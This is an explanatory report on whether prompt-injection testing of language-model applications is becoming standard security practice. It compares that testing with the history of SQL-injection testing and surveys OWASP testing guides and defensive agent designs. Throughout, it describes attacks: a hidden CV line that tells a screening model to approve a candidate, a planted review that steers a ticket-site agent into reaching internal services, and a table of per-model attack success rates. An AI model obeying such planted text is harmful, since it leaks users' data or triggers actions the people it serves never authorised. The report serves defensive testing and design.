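# Security Testing of AI Applications on the Web Model: Is Prompt-Injection Assessment Becoming Standard Practice?

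## Web security testing, prompt injection, and what counts as standard practice

Prompt injection is an attack on a language-model application, which is software that sends text to a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and uses the reply. Support chatbots and document assistants are examples. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. An agent is a language-model application that can also act through tools, for example by sending email, running code or changing records. An injection into a chatbot may produce only an embarrassing answer, but the same attack on an agent can leak or alter data.

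Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a website attack from the 1990s. Companies have tested their websites for SQL injection for about twenty years, with the help of guides, checklists, contract terms and specialist firms that developed for that work. Companies that build language-model applications have now begun to order similar tests for prompt injection. Whether those tests are becoming standard practice depends on what "standard practice" meant for web security, where testing took longer to establish and worked less completely than the phrase suggests.

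### SQL injection and the fix for it

Most websites keep their records in a database and fetch them with commands in SQL, a language for querying databases. Suppose a bank's website asks for a customer's name and pastes it between the single quotation marks in a command that amounts to "find the account balance of the user called '...'". This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because SQL also uses the apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text. The database treats the name as O, tries to process the remaining letters as part of the command, and returns an error.

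The error O'Brien accidentally caused shows that text a visitor types can become part of the command itself. An attacker can choose that text so that it forms a working command. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, the attacker can then steal information, tamper with it, delete it or make it unavailable (*Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, 2024).

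A parameterised query removes the problem. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guides to software security, and OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* prints an account-balance query much like the bank's in an unsafe and a safe version. In the safe version the developer writes the whole command in advance, puts a placeholder where the name will go, and passes the name separately:

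`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The structure of the command is fixed before the name arrives, so the database searches for a user whose name matches the entire typed string, including the apostrophe. O'Brien gets his balance, and an attacker's text matches no user. The developer doesn't have to guess what an attacker might type, which is the main advantage over filtering out dangerous input. CISA and the FBI describe filtering as brittle and often possible to bypass.

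A tester who finds a query built by string concatenation can tell the developer exactly what to change, then check that the change worked.

SQL injection persists even though developers know how to prevent it. CISA and the FBI issued their alert after attackers had used it in a file-transfer product to reach the product's users, affecting thousands of organisations. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that the flaw is "now rarely seen in websites". Yet it ranks second in the 2025 CWE Top 25, an annual ranking of software weaknesses, as Muhammad, Poll and Vranken point out in *Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*. They attribute such differences to method, since the CWE ranking counts published vulnerability records, while OWASP considers the share of applications that have a flaw and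 the flaw's impact. The two accounts can both be right, because researchers still report many cases even though a smaller share of applications has the flaw.

### How web testing became routine

OWASP first published its Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications, in 2003. The eighth and current edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), draws on data from over 2.8 million applications. Injection has dropped from third place to fifth but remains one of the most tested categories. The list was always meant to raise awareness, and NVISO, a firm that carries out penetration tests, describes it that way in *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026). Muhammad and colleagues say more bluntly that it is a first step and not a standard.

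Merchants soon had a business reason to care about the volunteer project's list. In December 2004, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS) set security rules for merchants and others that handle card payments. It required them to develop web software according to secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's, cited the Top 10 by title, and named SQL injection among the coding flaws to prevent. It also included a general requirement to test security systems and processes regularly.

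The OWASP Testing Guide, now the Web Security Testing Guide (WSTG), explained how to carry out a test, which neither document did. OWASP traces the guide back to 2003. Version 2 followed in February 2007, version 3 in December 2008 and version 4 in September 2014. The guide groups its tests by area, such as how a website manages user identities, handles errors and keeps a visitor logged in. Each test has its own identifier, so testers can state in a report which ones they ran. The newest finished version is 4.2, and OWASP is developing version 5.0. *OWASP Web Security Testing Guide v4.2 released* (2020), on victoria.dev, reprints the release announcement for version 4.2.

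The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) describes what a secure application should look like, which a testing method alone does not. It is a numbered list of security requirements, each written so that an assessor can check whether an application meets it. One entry requires protection against operating-system command injection, a relative of SQL injection in which a visitor's input ends up in a command to the server, and names the acceptable techniques. OWASP sponsored the project in 2008 and dates the first edition to 2009. The stated aim was to make "security verification" more consistent across the market, since one firm's could be far shallower than another's. Buyers could write ASVS requirements into contracts, and developers could build to them.

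Version 5.0.0 of ASVS appeared on 30 May 2025. It has approximately 350 requirements in 17 categories, according to Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. *What's new in ASVS v5* (Yardeni, 2026), a talk by a member of the working group, lists uses ranging from code review and developer training to penetration tests and purchasing decisions. OWASP has since modelled a counterpart for AI systems on ASVS.

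The payment rule, meanwhile, became much more exact. The present text is version 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). It was still the version in use in July 2026, when the council closed a round of comments on it, as Malone's page for *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2026) records. Its Requirement 11.4 obliges an organisation to:

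- write down a penetration-testing method based on approaches the industry accepts, with OWASP's among the examples;
- test from inside and outside its network at least once every 12 months, and again after any significant change;
- use a qualified tester, who may be an employee but must be organisationally independent;
- correct exploitable weaknesses according to their risk, and repeat the test to verify the corrections.

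Application tests must check at least for a specified set of common attacks, the first of which is injection, including SQL injection. Since 31 March 2025, hosting companies that serve many customers on shared systems have had to either show those customers evidence of suitable tests or promptly give them access to run their own.

PCI DSS is an industry standard, not a law. Payment brands and the banks that process card payments for merchants decide who must comply. It applies only to organisations that handle card data or could affect its security, so it doesn't cover a newspaper's website with no payment page.

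The dates also give some reason not to overstate what testing achieved. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced prepared statements, the mechanism behind parameterised queries, in 2004. By the end of that year the web had a fix for SQL injection, a public list that warned of it and a commercial rule against it. Yet David C says attacks peaked only around 2010, and he attributes the later decline to better defaults and approaches, which a decade of breaches had prompted. Testing may well have helped to spread these improvements, but he doesn't credit it separately.

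New kinds of test also take time to reach ordinary practice, and prompt injection was named only four years ago. OWASP says a researcher's new testing method can take anywhere from weeks to years to be adopted in tools and processes, so it fills two of the ten places in its list from a survey of practitioners instead of from test data.

### Penetration tests, red teaming, audits and certificates

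A company that describes its AI application as "independently assessed" may mean any of several quite different things.

| Kind of assessment | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | An agreed target, permission to attack it, a time limit, and more or less information about how the system works | A report of findings, each a single weakness with a severity rating |
| Red teaming | An attacker's goal, such as obtaining a certain file, and wide freedom in how to pursue it | An account of whether and how the team reached the goal |
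| Audit | Stated requirements, with documents, interviews and records as evidence | A judgement on whether the system or organisation meets each requirement |
| Certification | The result of an evaluation against a published standard | A formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets that standard |

The PCI Security Standards Council distinguishes a penetration test from a vulnerability scan, in which a tool searches a system for known weaknesses. A tester may start with a scan, but the rest of the work is highly manual. The tester exploits a weakness, uses the access gained to look for the next one, and often chains several together. The council adds that a penetration test is not truly a test, since nobody can pass or fail it. Its best outcome is a list of weaknesses that the organisation did not know about, and a report with no findings usually reflects badly on the tester.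 A clean report on an AI application does not prove that the application is safe, and web testers were warning against that inference long before AI applications were being tested.

In an audit under the same standard, the assessor checks that testing was done as required, rather than attacking the system. For the yearly penetration test, the assessor examines the scope and results of the most recent one and interviews staff to verify that a qualified, independent person carried it out. The audit can therefore be flawless even if the penetration tester was mediocre.

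Certification adds a public statement, which can become outdated. The council lists payment software that a qualified assessor has evaluated against its requirements. If a customer modifies the software, the customer's own assessment has to be more thorough, because the modified copy may no longer resemble the version the assessor saw. Testing firms can also hold credentials. CREST, which accredits security-testing companies, runs a programme with OWASP for firms that test applications against ASVS.

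Red teaming is the loosest of these terms. It refers to adversarial testing built around an attacker's goals, and is usually broader and less standardised than a penetration test. AI companies often also use the term for attempts to make a model produce offensive or dangerous text, which may not involve a security breach. A firm can therefore truthfully report that it "red-teams" its models without having tested any application for prompt injection.

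### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

A language-model application usually joins the developer's instructions, the user's message, and perhaps a relevant document or web page into one prompt, which it sends to the model. Prompt injection exploits this step by getting hostile text into the prompt. In the direct form, the attacker types that text into the application, for instance in its chat box.

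In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads later, such as a web page, an email or a CV. The attacker does not need access to the application. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that instructs a model to score a candidate's submitted CV against the requirements for a job. One candidate has hidden a line of text in the CV that tells the model to drop its task and approve the candidate. The model processes that line with everything else, and if the attack works, the candidate gets an interview regardless of what the rest of the CV contains.

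O'Brien's apostrophe and the hidden line should both have been treated as data, but each ended up working as part of a command. David C argues that the similarity ends there, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and so has no equivalent of a parameterised query. If he is right, a tester can report the weakness but cannot give the developer a complete fix.

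The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and David C links to a post on the subject that the programmer Simon Willison published on 12 September of that year. By December 2025, prompt injection was first in OWASP's separate list of risks for language-model applications. David C reports that many colleagues with web security experience misunderstand it because they take it for another kind of SQL injection, so existing web testers may not be able to simply add it to their list.

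He advises treating prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after all chosen protections are in place, and limiting the damage through design. For an agent, he proposes assuming that a successful injection is as bad as the worst thing an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A test of such a system has to establish what the agent can access as well as what an attacker can make the model do.

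### Five criteria for standard practice

No authority defines when a security test has become standard practice. The history of web testing suggests five conditions, which can also be applied to prompt-injection testing.

1. **An agreed written method.** Testers at different firms work from published procedures that are close enough for a buyer to know what the test covered. The WSTG plays this part for websites. A firm's private list of attacks does not meet the condition, however good the list is.

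2. **A duty to test.** Someone who can impose consequences requires the test, whether a legislator, a regulator, a payment network or a large customer. Recommendations help to prepare a duty, but an organisation can ignore them at no cost.

3. **Qualified testers.** Buyers have some means of telling competent testers from the rest. For penetration tests the PCI Security Standards Council suggests looking at certifications, years of experience, and the type and scope of earlier jobs. A certificate in web testing is weaker evidence where the tester will face a language model.

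4. **Regular use by most who deploy.** The majority of organisations that run language-model applications have them tested, and do so again at intervals or after important changes. Evidence for this needs a denominator. A testing firm's count of its own customers has none.

5. **Results that lead to fixes or decisions.** Somebody acts on the report. For SQL injection the action is normally a repair and a second test. For prompt injection it may be a decision to take a tool away from an agent, to require human approval for certain actions, or not to launch. David C makes the last possibility explicit: a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

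Some of these conditions can be met without the others. A profession can have an excellent manual that few people use, and a legal duty can produce a yearly report that nobody reads. In the payment-card industry, Requirement 11.4 covers a method, a duty, qualified testers and follow-up, but its text is not evidence of how many organisations comply.

That fourth condition is hard to prove even for the web. OWASP's latest data covers 2.8 million applications, but nobody knows how many applications went untested. The total may also include repeats, since OWASP asked contributors to state whether their figures contained retests of the same applications. Much of the data comes from automated tools, not from penetration tests in the council's sense. Web testing earned its reputation without a precise census, so it would be unfair to demand one for AI testing. A fair comparison requires survey figures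 that show a clear majority among respondents who were not chosen for their interest in security. The survey question should also distinguish a prompt-injection test from a general security review.

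## Whether prompt injection can be tested like a web vulnerability

David C is probably right that a language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. But a language-model application also contains a lot of ordinary software, which web testers already know how to test.

### One stream of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply by predicting one token after another. The developer's instructions and a candidate's CV reach it as a single sequence. David C writes that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", with no boundary between the instructions and the CV.

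Developers have tried to add the missing boundary between instructions and data. They can train a model to prioritise their instructions over anything in the data, wrap outside text in markers that identify it as data, or scan all input with a detector. David C accepts that such measures can make attacks harder, but he is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, likewise found that existing defences reduce the risk without removing it.

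Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this argument into a theorem. They consider a model that converts trusted instructions and untrusted text into numbers in the same way and then processes both together. Suppose an observer sees one of the resulting internal representations and has to guess whether it came from the developer or from outside. If both are equally likely, the lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

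`½ × (1 − TV)`

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two groups of representations differ. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. The error disappears only at 1. At the level of single tokens the groups do overlap, because words such as "you" and "write" occur in both. With three models' vocabularies, the authors found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of developers' instructions also occurred in users' messages. For the deeper layers they assume some overlap, and their measurements on one small model are consistent with that. They add that training covers finitely many examples while an attacker can encode the same content in unlimited ways. Their conclusion is that no defence working only inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions, for instance about using a tool, will stay the same when only the encoding changes.

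The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that prompt injection is unsolvable or estimate how often attacks succeed. In the paper's small trial, two models refused the harmful requests under all five attack techniques. The property analysed also differs from resistance to injection. A model that followed every instruction in a CV, however encoded, would satisfy it but be useless for screening candidates. For a tester, the most useful part is the list of cases where the theorem doesn't apply, which includes systems where a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

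### The confused deputy

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The older term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so it overwrote the records regardless of the customer's own permissions.

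The code that wrote the output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's inability to keep the customer's authority separate from its own. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected that file but no other sensitive files. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred cure was a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer supplies a capability for the output file, and the compiler can write the output only where that capability allows.

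An agent that reads a stranger's email with its user's permissions is in the same position as the compiler. Programmers could rewrite the compiler to specify whose authority it was using for each file, but they can't rely on a language model to do this because the stranger's text may change what the model specifies. David C therefore thinks designers should limit the agent's powers. He repeats a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading mail from the public would then have only the tools its owner would give the public.

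### What happens to a finding

A web tester can normally close a finding once the repair has passed a second test. A prompt-injection finding may have to stay open.

Suppose a tester reports that hidden text in a CV gets a candidate approved, and the developer adds a filter. The tester resubmits the CV and the attack fails. This shows only that one wording failed once, whereas the same result after fixing an SQL injection with a parameterised query would be good evidence that the fix works for any input. Deciding how many wordings and repetitions are enough is a statistical question, and no number of tests can guarantee that the filter will always work.

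The developer could instead have a recruiter read every CV before the company sends an invitation. The model is still as easy to fool, but a successful injection now wastes a few minutes of the recruiter's time. The tester can confirm that the approval step exists and cannot be bypassed. The finding stays open with a lower severity, and somebody at the company has to accept the remaining risk.

A useful report would keep these two outcomes separate, because a client who sees both marked "resolved" will assume that both are permanent. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. They should be equally wary of a test report that marks an injection finding as resolved because of a filter.

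### The case for continuity

Much of the damage from prompt injection depends on flaws that web testers have known for years. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) argues that injection is best understood as a bridge to those flaws. The model usually passes the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's output, rather than creating the weakness itself. In one case the paper cites, a shop's chatbot disclosed other customers' contact details because the function that looked up orders never checked who was asking. A web tester would record that as an access-control failure and know how to have it fixed.

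The official CWE list of software weaknesses also gives prompt injection its own entry, which GCVE's *CWE 1427* reproduces. The entry traces the weakness to ordinary stages of development, such as architecture and design.

To test the idea, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket website with an AI assistant. The assistant's only tool fetches any web address the model supplies. Outsiders cannot reach the administrative interface on the website's server, but the assistant can because it runs on that server. Web testers call the resulting flaw server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests that the attacker could not make directly.

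Four of the five scenarios were direct attacks through the chat window, in which the attacker tried to find out which services were running, read user records, change data, or change data through an address that returns no content. In the indirect scenario, the attacker planted text in a concert review, and the assistant read it when an innocent user asked about the event. Each scenario ran ten times per model, within a single conversation, in April 2026. The tests also included a hardened prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others, but no code enforced the list.

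The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten.

| Model | Find services | Read records | Change data | Change data, no content returned | Indirect, plain prompt | Indirect, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
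| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four direct columns come from the plain prompt. The hardened prompt stopped every direct attack on every model, but the indirect attack still succeeded ten times out of ten against Llama 3.3, up from six with the plain prompt. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that hardening made Llama more vulnerable, but that inference is shaky because they also added text to the planted review to get past the hardened prompt. The ten successes are enough to support their main point that instructions in a prompt should not be the main security boundary.

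The results also show why a tester has to try both direct and indirect attacks. Nearly every direct attack succeeded against Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1, but none of the indirect ones did. GPT-oss completely resisted two of the direct attacks, but with the plain prompt it followed the planted review half the time.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack, but the application had the same flaws when it ran on them. A company that tested it only with one of those models might record no successful attack, then switch to a cheaper model and expose its user records. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider it most important to change the application's code so that the model names a concert and the application checks the name and builds the address itself. They would also block the assistant's network access to internal services and require a login for the administrative interface. A web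 tester can check whether all three measures are in place.

Parameterised queries, the long-standing defence against SQL injection, still protect the values that go into a command. They are not enough when the model writes the command itself, because an attacker may then influence the command's structure. In that case, the paper recommends limiting the database account to read-only access to an approved set of tables.

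### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

OWASP now gives similar advice for language-model applications in general. In its 2026 list of risks, published in August, it again ranks prompt injection first and tells developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP recommends limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, spoke of "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and of enforceable controls around it.

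*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) had already explained how to build such a system. Its principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | The fixed rule | What injected text can still do |
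|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a set list of actions and never reads the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to its actions before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
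| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads that text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model composes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

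If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, a plan-then-execute agent commits to two steps in advance, reading the calendar and emailing that manager. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or a new recipient, though it can change the body of the email. Map-reduce would suit David C's recruitment example. The candidate's hidden line might still win them an interview, but it could not affect other candidates' scores.

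David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues as one of the first major publications on this approach. Their system, CaMeL, is a code-then-execute design that labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Ordinary software checks these labels before a tool acts. Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities, the term Hardy used.

Fixed rules make agents less useful, but published estimates of how much vary widely. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's reported results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack within its stated scope succeeded. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a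 competing defence, reports a much larger loss of usefulness. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL again stopped every attack, but its usefulness when there were no attacks fell by more than half. The 77% figure came from o3, a stronger model, which may explain much of the gap, since the agent has to write a working program before it sees the data.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security firm that builds tools of this kind, ran their own test of Progent, a rule-checking layer that developers can add to an existing agent. With a small open model, successful attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with knowledge of the defence did no better. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 45% to 27%. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a better result from October, with no successful attacks in any of AgentDojo's four task groups, even by an attacker who kept adjusting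 to the defended agent's behaviour. The agent became moderately less useful in most groups. But that experiment used what the paper calls oracle policies, meaning that the right rules were already available, whereas a company would have to write them.

The approach does not work for some tasks. If a user wants an agent to read an email and add an event to the calendar if the email is a meeting request, the email has to influence the action. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem. The usual answer is to ask the user for approval, but users who see many such requests tend to stop reading them. Rules about actions also don't prevent a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that even perfectly separating instructions from data would not keep false data out of the details of a legitimate action, such as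 a payment based on an invoice with the wrong account number.

### What a tester can verify

In a system with fixed rules, the tester can start by assuming the attacker controls the model, then check what the rest of the system permits. Narisetty and colleagues provide a checklist that J. P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. The mechanism that approves actions must run every time, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify.

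A tester can check each requirement with ordinary methods. For the first, the tester looks for any route to a tool that bypasses the mechanism. For the second, the tester tries to change the rules through text the agent reads. This check matters for Progent because a language model writes its rules, even though ordinary code enforces them. For the third, the tester reviews the code, which is feasible for a short list of permissions but not for a model with billions of parameters.

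The tester should also check how the system decides which text to trust. Most designs trust whatever the user enters, including a paragraph copied from a hostile website. One system that Narisetty and colleagues examined treats text with a missing label as trusted. A developer can correct this default, and a tester can confirm the fix. The tester can also check monitoring. David C expects attackers to need several tries and recommends logging failed tool calls, so the tester can check whether the test's own failures appeared in the logs.

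These checks have definite answers, which should stay the same when the model changes, as long as no model takes part in the enforcement. Passing them does not prove that an application is safe, but web testers are used to limits of that sort. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, shows that the system can leak information through side channels, such as errors that an attacker provokes.

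Prompt injection can be tested like a web vulnerability when the flaw is in permissions, access control, the handling of model output or the rules around tools. A tester can report such a flaw, confirm the repair and close the finding. This process doesn't work when harm depends on what the model writes or does within those rules. In that case, the tester can measure how often attacks succeed and describe the worst result, and the company has to decide whether both are acceptable. Testing an agent with few tools and strict rules mostly means looking for flaws that can be repaired. For a document assistant that only produces summaries, the main injection risk is a false summary, which a retest cannot rule out.

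## How a language-model application is tested, according to the published guides

A firm that tests for prompt injection has to find flaws that a developer can repair, and also measure attacks on the model that no repair will fully stop. Four free guides describe how to do this, each covering a different part of the work:

- The *AI Testing Guide*, which OWASP (2025) released on 26 November of that year, is a catalogue of test cases.
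- OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), dated 23 January, explains how to plan a programme of adversarial testing. OWASP describes it as an introductory primer.
- The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), released on 28 May, deals only with agents. The alliance is a non-profit body that publishes advice on cloud security.
- OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* is a chapter of a larger online guide to AI security. It gives the most detailed procedure for testing prompt injection.

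The guides are closely linked to one another and to web testing. In the conference talk *AI Inside*, Meucci (2025) lists himself as leader of OWASP's web testing guide from 2006 to 2020 and of the *AI Testing Guide* since 2025. The AI Exchange worked on the alliance's guide and recommends it as the main method for red-teaming agents.

Suppose an online shop has built a support assistant that handles customer email. It looks up orders, searches past support tickets, sends replies and issues refunds. Staff must approve refunds over £50. They can also type instructions to the assistant, but customers can reach it only by email. Before launch, the shop hires a firm to test it.

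### Scope and permission

The first step is to decide which applications to test and why. OWASP's red-teaming guide suggests starting with those that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data, and notes that internal applications may be less risky than public ones. The support assistant is a strong candidate because it handles customers' data, pays out money and reads text from anyone with an email address.

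The shop and the testers agree to test whether an outsider can get a refund that the shop doesn't owe or another customer's data. The testers also need written permission, as in any penetration test, and a safe test environment. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live system. Because a successful attack on the live assistant would pay out real money, the shop could provide a full copy with invented customers and a dummy payment account. The testers would record any differences between the copy and the live system.

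A request for a test "according to OWASP" leaves the scope open. The *AI Testing Guide* covers what OWASP calls trustworthiness, which includes bias and false statements as well as security. The red-teaming guide is similarly broad. The alliance's guide (Huang, 2025) excludes ordinary application testing, risk ranking and detailed advice on repairs. The OWASP AI Exchange also leaves ordinary application testing to other guides, but recommends combining it with AI testing for agents, since a server that provides an agent's tools may be open to SQL injection.

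The shop should ask for both kinds of testing. If it orders only "AI red teaming", the testers may not check whether the refund system verifies who is entitled to a refund.

### Mapping what the assistant reads and can do

Before choosing attacks, testers list every way outside text can reach the model and every action the model can trigger. For the support assistant, the list might look like this.

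| Part of the assistant | Who can influence it | What an attacker might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | A way to plant instructions |
| Delivery notes in order records | Customers | Instructions that the model reads days or weeks later |
| Past support tickets | Customers and staff | Planted text, or another customer's details, in a search result |
| Staff instruction box | Staff, or someone using a staff account | A way to inject instructions directly |
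| Order lookup | The model | Another customer's order |
| Refund tool | The model, with staff approval above £50 | Money |
| Outgoing email | The model | A way to send data out |

Only the staff instruction box allows direct prompt injection. An outsider would have to use the indirect routes, so a tester who tried attacks only in that box would miss the most likely ones.

The map also shows which combinations of abilities are dangerous. This assistant can read text from outsiders and pay them, so the testers concentrate on whether that text can trigger a payment.

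### Choosing threats

The map still leaves too many possible attacks to try, so the testers choose the ones that matter most. The alliance's guide offers 12 categories of test for agents, and Huang refers readers to a separate framework for modelling the threats themselves. Several categories apply directly to the support assistant:

- **Goal and instruction manipulation.** Can a customer's email replace the shop's instructions?
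- **Critical system interaction.** Can the assistant misuse the payment system?
- **Checker out of the loop.** Can a refund over £50 go through without staff approval?
- **Knowledge base poisoning.** Can an old ticket mislead the assistant when it answers a new one?
- **Untraceability.** Can the shop find out afterwards why the assistant issued a refund?

Another category covers attacks on groups of cooperating agents. The shop has only one agent, so the testers can leave that category out and give the reason in the report. They would need to reconsider if the shop later added a second agent to check the first.

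The testers also decide how thoroughly to test each category in the guides, which requires knowledge of the business. They might try many attacks on the refund tool but only a few that aim to slow the assistant down, because staff could answer the shop's email themselves for an afternoon.

### The test cases

OWASP's public repository for the *AI Testing Guide* contains 32 test cases, arranged in four layers. *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, a post about the release on the security blog Hacker Noob Tips, summarises what each layer covers.

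| Layer | Test cases | What it covers | One case, applied to the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompts, interfaces and the logic around the model | Agentic behaviour limits: can the assistant exceed its role? |
| Model | 7 | Robustness, alignment and resistance to attack | Goal alignment: does the model keep to the shop's aims? |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Pipelines, orchestration and the running environment | Plugin boundary violations: can a tool reach things it shouldn't? |
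| Data | 5 | Integrity, privacy and origin of data | Runtime exfiltration: can data leak while the assistant works? |

The application layer has separate test cases for direct prompt injection (AITG-APP-01) and indirect prompt injection (AITG-APP-02). If the report the shop receives lists only AITG-APP-01, the testers have covered the staff instruction box but not the customers' emails.

Testers may be unable to run some test cases. For example, if the shop rents its model from another company, it probably can't inspect the training data for poisoning. The testers can ask the supplier for evidence, but they should not mark the case as passed just because they found nothing.

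A test case in the AI guide has much the same form as one in the Web Security Testing Guide. The web guide's SQL injection test, WSTG-INPV-05, has a summary, objectives, instructions, remediation advice and references. According to Hacker Noob Tips, each case in the AI guide has an objective, a description of the test, guidance on interpreting the response and a recommended remedy.

The larger difference is in interpreting the response. A web tester who enters an apostrophe and gets a database error can usually repeat the request and get the same error. TechTargetジャパン's *プロンプトインジェクションはなぜ防げない？* (2026), an article based on a talk by Salesforce's Jason Ross, contrasts the clear success or failure of an SQL injection test with a language model's variable replies, and compares attacking a model to persuasion. The web guide can also give separate instructions for databases such as MySQL and Oracle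 because each has its own syntax. An attack on a language model can be worded in almost any way, so a test case can only describe the general approach and give examples.

The word "layer" can also cause confusion because the guides divide the work differently. OWASP's red-teaming guide divides it into the model, the implementation (such as prompts and filters), the wider system, and the interactions with people and other agents while the system runs. The OWASP AI Exchange divides penetration tests of agents into the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents. Both schemes have four parts, so a report that claims to cover "all four layers" should name them.

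### Running the tests

The testers first check that the assistant works normally by sending an ordinary request for an £80 refund and confirming that the refund waits for staff approval. Without this check, as the OWASP AI Exchange points out, they could not tell whether a control had failed under attack or had never worked.

Next, the testers collect known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool and adapt them to the shop. A standard set may include many attempts to make the model produce offensive text, but refunds and customer data matter more to the shop. Adapting the attacks takes creativity and a good understanding of the application.

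Testers also need a way to detect whether each attack succeeded. For a data leak, software can search the assistant's reply for an invented customer's phone number. For a refund, the testers should check the dummy payment account, because the reply might mention a refund that the assistant never issued or omit one that it did. The OWASP AI Exchange generally prefers checking such downstream effects to scanning the model's output.

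The attacks should follow the same route as real ones, so the testers send emails through the shop's mail system, with its filters switched on, instead of pasting text into the model. They test attachments and delivery notes separately because the application may process each differently.

Testers should test past tickets in three stages. They submit a ticket containing planted text through the normal process, confirm that the assistant's search can find it, and then check whether the model follows the text. If they skipped the second stage, they might conclude that the model had resisted text it never received. The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends planting text in documents that should rank low in a search, since these can still turn up unexpectedly. Testers should also try to forge details such as a document's author, to see whether the assistant trusts a ticket more when it appears to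 come from staff.

Some of the most informative tests bypass the model:

- The testers search the ticket store with one customer's permissions. If another customer's ticket comes back, the test fails even if the model would decline to use it.
- They send requests straight to the refund tool, for example for an amount above £50 without approval. A limit that exists only in the model's instructions will not stop these requests.
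- They delete a ticket and check that the search no longer finds it. A stored copy could otherwise keep planted text in use after staff thought they had removed it.
- They check that the assistant cannot alter or suppress its own logs while under attack.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, similarly treats testing an application's output and testing its components as separate tasks.

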